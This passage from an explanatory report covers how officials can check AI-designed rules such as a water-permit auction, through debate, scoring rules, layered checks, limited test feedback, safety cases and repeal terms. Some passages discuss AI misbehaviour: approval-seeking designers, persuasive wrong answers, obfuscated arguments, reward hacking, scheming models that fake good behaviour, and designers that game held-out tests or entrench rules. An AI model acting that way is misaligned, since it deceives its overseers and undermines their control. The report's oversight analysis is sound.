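| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI product. But a board that has received ten good small proposals from a vendor is in much the same position when the eleventh arrives.

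Other experiments found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They moved to the AI's side of a key threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so bad advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7 percent of assessments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A board could therefore also make the opposite mistake and reject a good auction because an AI designed it.

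### Which steps help

People rely less on AI when they shouldn't if they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The order may matter less when the advice is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Explanations are less dependable. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Citations can make checking easier. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations to people checking the paperwork for court rulings against defendants who never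 responded. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 26 percent. For the auction, "Farm A pays 8 under rule 3" is a useful explanation because reviewers can check it against the rule, while a ten-page rationale may only be persuasive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. If members have to write a memo to vote no but only tick a box to vote yes, the extra work favors approval. Time pressure did not make the medical experts give in to bad advice more often, but it did make their errors larger.

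A vendor's good reputation can also lead reviewers to check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked briefs by an AI drafter that made errors 30 percent of the time. When the researchers told the reviewer that the error rate was 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. The study tested only one model, which was following the costs given in its prompt, but hiding a vendor's track record until members have voted is an easy precaution.

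A board can also keep the human and AI judgments separate until the end. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from ten earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. One person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice, mostly because people tend to stick with their own answers. When correct advice contradicted them, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas the second person chose the AI's answer in 71 percent of such cases.

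The procedure did about 10 points better than showing people the advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. On these averages, the procedure does better overall only if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time. In the ten experiments, it was right 77 percent of the time. An approval-seeking designer tends to make the mistakes that people miss, so the board should get its AI judgment from a system other than the designer.

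There is less evidence for the other steps, so a board should measure whether its review works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests testing reviewers with planted errors, as one would test a red team, and comparing how often they overrule the AI with how often the AI is wrong. If a tenth of a vendor's proposals are flawed and the board has approved all 40, it has probably approved about four flawed ones.

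### Making the designer commit to numbers

A claim that the drought surcharge will "substantially reduce water use" can hardly turn out to be wrong. The state can instead ask for a range that has an 80 percent chance of containing a specific result, and score the range once the result is in. Suppose three vendors forecast the average monthly saving per household that the large pilot, with about 125 towns, will measure in its first year. If a vendor's range runs from $l$ to $u$ and the result is $x$, its score is

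$$(u - l) + 10\max(l - x,\ 0) + 10\max(x - u,\ 0).$$

Lower scores are better. A vendor's score is 1 point for each gallon of width in its predicted range, plus 10 points for each gallon by which the range misses the measured saving. The pilot then measures a saving of 200 gallons.

| Vendor | Range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 to 1,100 | 200 | 700 | 7,200 |
| B | 100 to 450 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
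| C | 0 to 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Vendor A was overconfident, and Vendor C was right but told the state almost nothing.

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Raising the top of the range by one gallon always loses 1 point, but it avoids losing 10 points if the result is above the new top. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher result is above 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best range leaves out a 10 percent chance at each end and has, by the forecaster's own estimate, an 80 percent chance of containing the result.

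The score has to affect the vendor's pay, so the state could hold back part of the fee until the results are in. It should pay each vendor according to its own score, because if only the best score wins the next contract, a vendor may do better by gambling on a very narrow range. One forecast can also succeed by luck, so the state should ask for dozens, including forecasts of the number of late bills and appeals. With only 40 towns, the pilot's results will be noisy enough that even a vendor that knew the true saving exactly would need a range about 740 gallons wide.

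Good scores on one-year forecasts are weak evidence that a forecaster can predict results ten years out. Suppose one vendor believes households will save 200 gallons every year, while another believes they will get used to the surcharge and their savings will halve each year. Both forecast 200 gallons for the first year and earn the same score. For the fifth year, the first vendor forecasts 200 gallons and the second about 13. Forecasters can also practice on thousands of quarterly results, but ten-year results are scarce, and most come from rules written under different conditions.

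The state can look for something that it can measure early and that the two theories predict differently. The saving will probably last if households are replacing their lawns, but it may not if they are only watering less often.

### AI critique and debate

The simplest kind of AI assistance is a critique. A separate AI system reads the proposal and states its strongest objection in a form a person can check, such as "Farm B earns 0.33 more if it bids 9." A board member then does the arithmetic and decides.

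Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent and replies:

1. Two equally capable AI systems take opposite sides of a question, such as whether any farm can gain by misreporting.
2. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. They answer each other for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than either of them decides which side is right.
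5. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, because an opponent needs to find only one false step in a story the liar has to keep consistent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested AI debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it.

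| Judges and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a one-sided argument did, and a vendor's sales presentation is one-sided. But guessing between two options is right half the time, so a board should not rely on 57.6 percent accuracy. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, although that gain was not statistically significant.

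*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps AI judges. One AI answered a programming or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic led judges to approve wrong answers less often and raised their scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement rather than the back-and-forth that followed.

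In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judge also checked less once there was a critic, and summarized the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and these problems had definite answers, unlike many policy questions. Still, before relying on a critic, a board can easily test it on proposals with known flaws and see whether members check its objections.

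Other formats may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the AI systems work together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that the judge can verify. Methods like these are still mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using them in production.

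### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Suppose a vendor's AI defends the surcharge with a 200-step argument in which one step is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because a similar surcharge failed elsewhere, but can only guess when the judge asks which step is wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 95 percent chance that all ten are sound, which makes the honest opponent look as if it is making excuses.

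Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It can arise even without a dishonest designer, because a model trained to win debates could drift toward long arguments that are hard to attack. Elasky and colleagues point to a newer method, prover-estimator debate, meant to reduce the problem. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and a second AI estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second AI can express doubt without locating the error.

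A board can also refuse to give credit for an argument it can't check. It could ask the vendor to divide the case for the surcharge into a few claims that can each be tested separately, such as "heavy users will cut back by at least 400 gallons." The board will reject a few good proposals this way, because some true and important arguments are long.

### When AI judges share their mistakes

Asking 100 AI judges instead of one is unlikely to solve these problems. When judges' errors are correlated, each extra judge adds little information, as with households in the same town. The table applies the formula from the pilot, using the forecasting study's correlation of 0.77 between different companies' models and a typical correlation of 0.2 between people.

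| Judges | Equivalent independent judges at 0.77 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

Forecasting differs from judging an auction, so the correlation could be lower. But Carro and colleagues' results point the same way. Weighted voting made groups of people more accurate, while no method of voting or discussion significantly improved groups of language models, even with more judges. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because blind spots spread, though they don't measure this.

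Discussion can make a panel less accurate. When the judges in Carro and colleagues' panels were alike, those who started in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. This is a good reason to record votes before discussion, and to put a farmer and a retired engineer on the panel along with models from different companies.

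Elasky and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favor answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output. A board can run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, limit the length of submissions, and exclude the model that wrote the proposal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies how showing an AI judge the procedure behind an answer can change how readily it approves, even when the answer is no better. The judges should therefore see the rules before the designer's account of how it arrived at them.

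### A simple rule or one that scores higher

Suppose the state has two versions of the surcharge. The simple one sets the same 12,000-gallon limit for everyone. The complex one calculates a separate limit for each household from 40 factors, including family size, soil and weather. A simulation predicts that the complex version will save 260 gallons per household, compared with 200 for the simple one.

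There are serious arguments for the complex version. A flat limit on water use can charge a family of eight for taking showers while missing a retired couple who water a large lawn. Officials who adopt a flat limit may end up handling the same complications less consistently through appeals. People can also accept a mechanism they don't understand if their own choice is simple. In the FCC's incentive auction, for example, a television station only had to accept or decline an offer.

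The simple version's main advantage is that residents know what to do. A household that can't predict its limit can't plan to stay below it, so the extra 60 gallons may never appear. Reviewers can also trace a simple rule by hand, and a favor to one neighborhood is easier to hide among 40 factors than in one sentence.

Complex rules also far outnumber simple ones, so a vendor can search through more of them, which inflates the complex rule's score. In the earlier model of drafts and errors, the best of 1,000,000 drafts scores 4.7 points higher on average than the best of 10 but is actually only 2.3 points better. The state should therefore ask for the best rule that fits on one page, test it and the full formula on cases the vendor hasn't seen, and add the complications one at a time. Family size alone might capture most of the gain. If the full formula still wins by enough to matter, the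 state could publish a calculator that shows every household its limit in advance.

### Check the design or trust the designer?

All these methods work only if people, with help, can still tell a good design from a bad one. Catalini and colleagues expect this to get harder, because the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of checking it. The alternative is to establish that the AI designer is trustworthy and then defer to it.

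Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has proposed handing AI safety research over to AI systems in stages. People would build AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, test their skill and behavior, and look for evidence that they aren't merely behaving well for the tests. Those systems would then take over the work of making the next generation safe. Each generation would be only somewhat more capable than the one before, so no one would have to judge a system far beyond their understanding.

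Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that this skips the central difficulty. Training can teach a system to solve problems if someone can recognize a correct solution. If the judges can't tell good arguments from bad ones, the system will instead learn to make arguments that exploit their weaknesses. He imagined a foundation that holds essay contests about its own mistakes and always gives the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on those verdicts won't tell the foundation that it is badly wrong. In a small example of this problem, Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made wrong answers more convincing.

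Clymer answered that he would train AI systems to imitate how reasonable people change their minds when they get new evidence, not to repeat people's current opinions. He thought the main task left for people was to detect and prevent faked good behavior. Another participant asked what would happen after someone detected it, since further training might remove the warning signs and leave the scheming. Clymer suggested using one detection tool to check whether training against another had worked, and acknowledged he didn't know how hard the problem would be.

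Researchers disagree about whether good behavior on work that people can check predicts good behavior on work that they can't. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* accepts that safe deference is demanding, because it requires AI systems that aren't scheming and that also do careful work on confusing questions where nobody can grade the result. The post mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem, and it warns that deferring in a rush carries huge risks. It also allows for deferring on one kind of task at a time. A water board could let an AI system calculate the rebates while its members decide how much water the town needs.

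The legal scholar Nick Caputo argues that AI could improve how public agencies gather information and reason, and make their decisions easier for outsiders to examine. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel replies that the main constraint on government is incentives. An agency that has already decided could use AI to write a better justification, and its published reasons may not be the ones it acted on.

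Broughel also worries about public comments on proposed rules. Writing a detailed comment used to take a lot of effort, so agencies could treat one as a sign that the sender knew something and had something at stake. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated. Caputo agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary, but suggests that legislatures, courts and the public could themselves use AI to examine agencies' decisions. The written reasons of a water board's members are therefore more useful if the farms can test them against the bids and payments.

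In late 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about deference. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people accept this because they think it is inevitable rather than good. He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own.

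A week later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that if AI makes safer decisions than people, as self-driving cars might, refusing to use it leads to avoidable deaths. Mills quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and OpenAI's Sam Altman also argued for keeping people in control.

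*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will. He said that Mills's article in Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as designing a drug, and that people should never trade legitimacy for efficiency. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by the article.

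Amodei's distinction is harder to apply to rules than to drugs. An AI system can design a permit auction from beginning to end, but the auction determines who gets water and who pays for it. A board that writes the specification and holds the final vote keeps its formal authority, but if its members can't explain why they chose one auction over another, the AI system has in practice made the decision.

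## Combining the checks, limiting retries and keeping a way to reverse

A board that wants to make the decision itself still has to choose which checks to run, since few can afford them all. Cheap checks usually come first. Suppose screening a proposal against the impossibility theorems costs $500 and rejects 30 percent of proposals, while a simulation costs $20,000 and rejects 40 percent. If the board screens first, it simulates only the 70 percent of proposals that pass, and the average cost is $14,500 per proposal. If it simulates first, the average is $20,300. When checks are independent, the cheapest order starts with the check that costs the least per proposal rejected.

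A pilot should come last, even if it is inexpensive, because its failures harm real people. A held-out check should also come late. The designer never sees its content or detailed results, but each use still reveals something about it.

| Check | Auction with exact rules | Tax schedule | Written ordinance | Harm the check can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and known theorems | Yes | Yes | Specification only | Almost none |
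| Expert reading | Who may bid, who hears complaints | Definitions and exemptions | Comparison with existing law | Almost none |
| Proof | Yes | Properties of the formula | Only parts written as code | False confidence |
| Simulation | If bidders meet repeatedly | Yes | Only to suggest what to test | False confidence |
| Red team | Collusion and false names | Tax avoidance | Loopholes | Someone may leak an exploit |
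| Held-out tests | Unseen bids and numbers of bidders | Unseen households and shocks | Unseen cases that lawyers have worked out | Each use reveals something |
| Pilot | If bidding may change over time | If the law allows | If the law allows | Real people bear the failures |

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, similarly divide checks on AI systems into formal ones such as proofs, empirical ones such as trials, and institutional ones such as appeals. They count software test suites as empirical because even a long list of passed tests is incomplete.

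Small rules don't need every check. The board can ask how much harm a rule could do before someone reverses it, and whether reversing it would undo the damage. Kingsland's water fee, which charged $25 a year instead of once, needed only a reading by the water superintendent and a promise of refunds. A permanent water right may be worth little money today, but it deserves more checking because the city can't easily take it back. The board should also add up the effects of all the small rules from one designer, since a vendor could otherwise avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into 50 small ones.

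### How much protection layers add

Suppose a proposal must pass three independent checks, each of which misses 20 percent of flawed proposals. The chance that all three miss a flawed proposal is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. This protects well against a single flawed proposal but poorly against a designer that keeps submitting new ones.

| Flawed proposals submitted | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
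|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 8 | Over 99.9% |

Combining checks also rejects more good proposals. If each of the three checks wrongly rejects 10 percent of good proposals, together they reject 27 percent. A board that receives 1,000 flawed proposals and 10 good ones would then approve about 8 flawed ones and 7 good ones.

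Shared blind spots make this much worse. Suppose 10 percent of flawed proposals have a flaw that none of the checks can detect, such as two farms being competitors when every check was designed on the assumption that they aren't. Each check still misses 20 percent overall, so testing the checks one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But about 10.1 percent of flawed proposals, or 101 of the 1,000, now get past all three. A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely help, but asking the farms whom they compete with might help a great deal, even if that check were weaker overall.

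A miss rate of 20 percent is realistic for some automated checks. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, 2025) built detectors for AI systems that get high scores without doing the intended task. In games and other simulated environments, the detectors caught 81.7 percent of the cases experts had identified, and about a fifth of their alarms were false. The researchers warn that results may be worse in practice, partly because systems can adapt to the detectors.

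### What a failed check teaches the designer

The table above assumes that each attempt is independent. A designer that gets feedback on why an attempt failed can improve its chance of passing the next time, even if it learns nothing about writing good rules.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how this works in machine-learning contests, where entrants predict hidden answers and a public leaderboard displays their scores. Suppose an entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses at 4,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the sets score slightly above 50 percent by luck. The entrant keeps those and, for each question, chooses the answer that most of them gave. Each of these sets is right slightly more often than wrong, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined entry should score about 61 percent on the hidden answers but only 50 percent on new questions. A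 rule designer could similarly shuffle clauses at random and combine the ones that appear most often in high-scoring drafts.

The amount of feedback determines how much a designer can learn. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds this learning by counting the answers a designer could receive. Suppose the authority draws its hidden tests at random, so that any given flawed proposal has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and a vendor gets three attempts on the same tests. If the vendor hears only "rejected", its next proposal can't depend on anything else about the tests, so it could have written all three in advance. More detailed answers let it choose among many possible next proposals, and the authority has to count every one.

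| What the vendor hears after a failure | Proposals it might submit over three attempts | Limit on the chance that a flawed one passes |
|---|---|---|
| "Rejected" | 3 | 0.3% |
| Which of three checks it failed first | 13 | 1.3% |
| A score from 0 to 99 | 10,101 | No guarantee |
| Pass or fail on each of ten requirements | About 1 million | No guarantee |

These limits cover the worst case, and few vendors would exploit the feedback so thoroughly. But limiting feedback only protects against vendors learning which tests the authority drew. If every possible test misses the same flaw, a vendor whose design has that flaw can pass on its first attempt.

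Blum and Hardt propose a compromise called the Ladder. The organizer releases an entry's score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats that best score. Random guesses rarely produce a clear improvement, and each improvement makes the next one less likely. With full scores, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the bias from the random-guessing attack by about 10. The Ladder's limit on error grows only in proportion to $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of hidden answers, so the same increase in submissions raises it by a factor of about 1.4. However, halving this limit takes eight times as many hidden answers.

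When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on judging photos, the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder withstands many submissions but may be vulnerable to entrants with many accounts. A vendor and all its subsidiaries should therefore share one limit on attempts.

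Dwork and colleagues' own method, Thresholdout, uses hidden data to check a claim that the designer has already measured on public data. If the two roughly agree, it repeats the public figure. If they don't, it releases the hidden figure with random noise added and counts the failure against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. As long as few claims fail, the number of questions it can safely answer can grow exponentially with the amount of hidden data. By contrast, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) found that a method that answers every question needs about 10 times as much hidden data to answer 100 times as many questions, and that no efficient method can do much better.

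To show the danger of reusing ordinary hidden data, Dwork and colleagues created a dataset of pure noise, for which no prediction method can be right more than half the time. When an analyst used the hidden half of the data both to choose variables and to test the result, the reported accuracy was over 63 percent, an error that Thresholdout prevented.

But the formal guarantee takes a lot of data, as *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) points out. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, ten answers accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, need about a million hidden cases, even if the method stops after one failed claim. A thousand answers need only about 1.7 million. A national tax authority might have that many records, but a water authority with three farms doesn't, so it should rely on strict limits:

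1. Publish the requirements and a set of practice cases, and let vendors see full results on those as often as they like.
2. Keep a second set of cases secret and answer only "pass" or "fail".
3. Allow each vendor three attempts, and log every proposal, including any it withdraws.
4. Use a final set once, on the proposal the board is about to adopt, and replace it if anyone leaks it.
5. Bar vendors by contract from training their systems on the secret results.

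This secrecy makes it harder for honest designers to fix mistakes. Suppose a good proposal has one typing error in ten clauses, and the vendor is told only that it failed. If the vendor rewrites a different random clause in each of its two remaining attempts, it has a 20 percent chance of choosing the right one. Detailed practice results should help vendors catch most errors like this. The board could also let an independent official see the secret results and point out clerical mistakes, and it could publish old cases once it retires them. The requirements themselves should never be secret, or vendors will fail for breaking rules they couldn't have known about.

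### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's stress tests

US bank regulators have had the same argument. The Federal Reserve tests how large banks would fare in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to set how much capital they must hold. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal and explained why in Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He predicted that banks would buy assets whose risks the published models underestimated and make their balance sheets look safer for the test. He also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks stop developing their own ways of finding risks. GARP (2026) quotes him comparing full disclosure to handing out the test questions in advance.

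The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, argued the other side in ABA Banking Journal (2025), saying that the tests had "limited transparency", results that varied unreasonably from year to year, and no meaningful appeals process. An honest vendor that is told only that it failed could make much the same complaint. The Fed adopted the changes by a 6–1 vote in September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026).

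It is too early to know how much banks will exploit the published models. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much. He also pointed out that the Fed can't take back models it has published. A board that isn't sure how much to disclose should therefore start with less and add an appeals process, because it can publish more later.

### Writing a safety case

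After the checks, someone has to explain why the results justify adoption. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that the owners of a safety case should keep it up to date until they retire the system. It also notes that the method has spread to healthcare and high-rise buildings. Part of a safety case for the repaired permit auction might look like this.

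| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No farm gains by misreporting | Proof that an outside economist has read | Each farm bids alone, under one name, and doesn't care who else wins | A side payment, a linked second bid, or two farms that compete |
| The town gets enough water | River readings from the pilot | Future droughts are no worse than in the pilot | A reading below the legal minimum |
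| The board can return to the old lottery within 30 days | A successful rehearsal | Trained staff and old records remain available | A failed rehearsal |

The red team has already shown that the first claim is false as written, because farms can profit by coordinating. The board can narrow the claim to farms acting alone, but then it needs another claim about how it will detect or limit collusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly separates claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints.

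AI companies have begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, introduces them along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. A case can also support a smaller decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, which must decide whether to fund more work. The case supports only the claim that a future deployment could be safe if the company adds specified controls and the evidence turns out as hoped. A water board could similarly use a short case to approve a pilot without approving the auction.

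Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The case rested on the claim that a model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They looked for disasters that had needed no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software installation at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

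CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm. They had to choose a threshold because DeepMind's case didn't define severe harm. The case was also unclear about where the company would use the model and what evidence would make the case invalid. A water board could check a vendor's safety case for these gaps in an afternoon. The board should have someone other than the vendor look for defeaters, because a vendor has little reason to look hard.

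### Terms of adoption

A safety case can be wrong, so the vote to adopt a rule should also settle how the rule can end. For the drought surcharge, the state might adopt these terms.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Cap | No household pays more than $240 a year, and no more than 120 towns take part in the first two years |
| Expiry date | The surcharge ends after four years unless the legislature renews it |
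| Monitoring threshold | Officials investigate any town of 500 households with 20 or more late bills in a month |
| Power to suspend | The state's utility commission can suspend the surcharge for 90 days without proving that anyone is at fault |
| Return to the old rule | Each town practices switching back to ordinary billing once a year |

In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University recommends that every large automated market have a mandatory stress test and a named regulator with the power to withdraw it. Konrad and colleagues would withhold approval from an AI system if its operator lacked any one of six safeguards, including monitoring and a way to withdraw the system, however strong the others were. They cite a review in which only 9 percent of documents for US-approved AI medical devices included a plan to study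 the device's performance after release.

If 2 percent of bills are normally late, a town of 500 households will average 10 late bills a month, and chance alone will bring it to the monitoring threshold of 20 or more about 0.3 percent of the time. With 1,000 towns, that means about three false alarms a month. If the surcharge doubles the rate of late bills, a town has roughly an even chance of reaching the threshold in any one month, and about a 90 percent chance of reaching it within three months if the months are independent. An alarm in one town should therefore lead to a phone call, and alarms in 20 towns at once should lead to a suspension.

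Officials should rehearse the return to the old rule because an improvised one can make things worse. At Knight Capital, all eight servers still held an old program that the firm no longer used. A technician installed new software on only seven, and the old program on the eighth sent faulty orders. Engineers responded by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, this activated the old program there too.

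Restoring the old rule, even perfectly, doesn't undo the losses farms suffered under the new one. If a farm loses its permit and pulls up an orchard, the trees will still be gone when the board brings back the lottery. The board can limit such losses by issuing one-year permits at first, although farms may then hesitate to plant trees.

### Rules that are hard to repeal

A legal power to repeal a rule may be useless if the rule has created enough supporters. In the earlier simulation, the repaired auction left Farms A and C better off than the lottery, so the farms would vote for it over the lottery by 2 to 1. But once Farms B and C learn to overbid, they earn more under the vendor's original auction than under the repaired one. If the authority adopts the original auction first, the farms would vote 2 to 1 against switching to the repaired one, even though the switch would leave an extra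 2 for the town.

New York City limited the number of taxi licenses in 1937, when a license cost $10. By 2014 some were selling for more than $1 million. Owners who had borrowed to buy one could be ruined if the city issued many more, so they had a strong reason to defend the limit even if it hurt passengers.

A rule can also change who decides on its future. The vendor's text might give permit holders two of the board's five seats or require their consent to any repeal. A contract can have the same effect if it includes a large termination fee or if only the vendor's software can read the bidding records. The change may also be gradual. Barr warned of a "one-way ratchet" in the stress tests, because banks would object to parts of the models that raised their capital requirements and ignore parts that underestimated risk.

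An approval-seeking designer could write rules that are hard to repeal without any plan to gain power. It will tend to do so if its training reward counts how many of its rules are still in force after ten years. Before voting on a rule, the board should list who could repeal it now and in five years, what majority they would need and who would lose money from a repeal. By default, the body that adopted the rule should be able to repeal it by the same majority.

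There are sometimes good reasons to make rules hard to reverse. A farm might not install expensive irrigation equipment unless it knows the rules will last, and constitutions protect minorities by being hard to change. The board can make a lasting promise, but it should do so deliberately and openly, and estimate what breaking the promise would cost.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Delay also harms people. The existing rule may be doing damage, and it probably never went through these checks. Suppose a sound new rule would save $1 million a month, the proposal has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and a six-month check would catch 80 percent of flaws. Waiting costs an average of 0.9 × 6 × $1 million, or $5.4 million. In return, the check has an 8 percent chance of preventing the harm that a flawed rule would do.

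| If the rule is flawed | Total harm | Average harm the check prevents | Wait for the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs $2 million a month, and the board suspends it after three months | $6 million | $0.48 million | No |
| It permanently damages the aquifer | $200 million | $16 million | Yes |

The check is worth the wait only if a flaw would cause more than $67.5 million in harm. A working suspension power can therefore replace some checking, but only for harm that people will notice in time and can stop.

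A check can delay other safeguards. *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) objects that the public review of the Fed's models led to a proposal to freeze banks' capital requirements at outdated levels instead of updating them with that year's test.

The board can save time by running checks in parallel. If a proof takes two months, a simulation four and a red team three, the board waits four months instead of nine. But it will sometimes pay to simulate a rule that the proof would have ruled out. In an emergency, it could adopt the rule in a few towns for 90 days, with a cap on payments, while the checks continue. Someone other than the vendor should estimate the harm from waiting, because a vendor that wants a quick approval has reason to exaggerate it.
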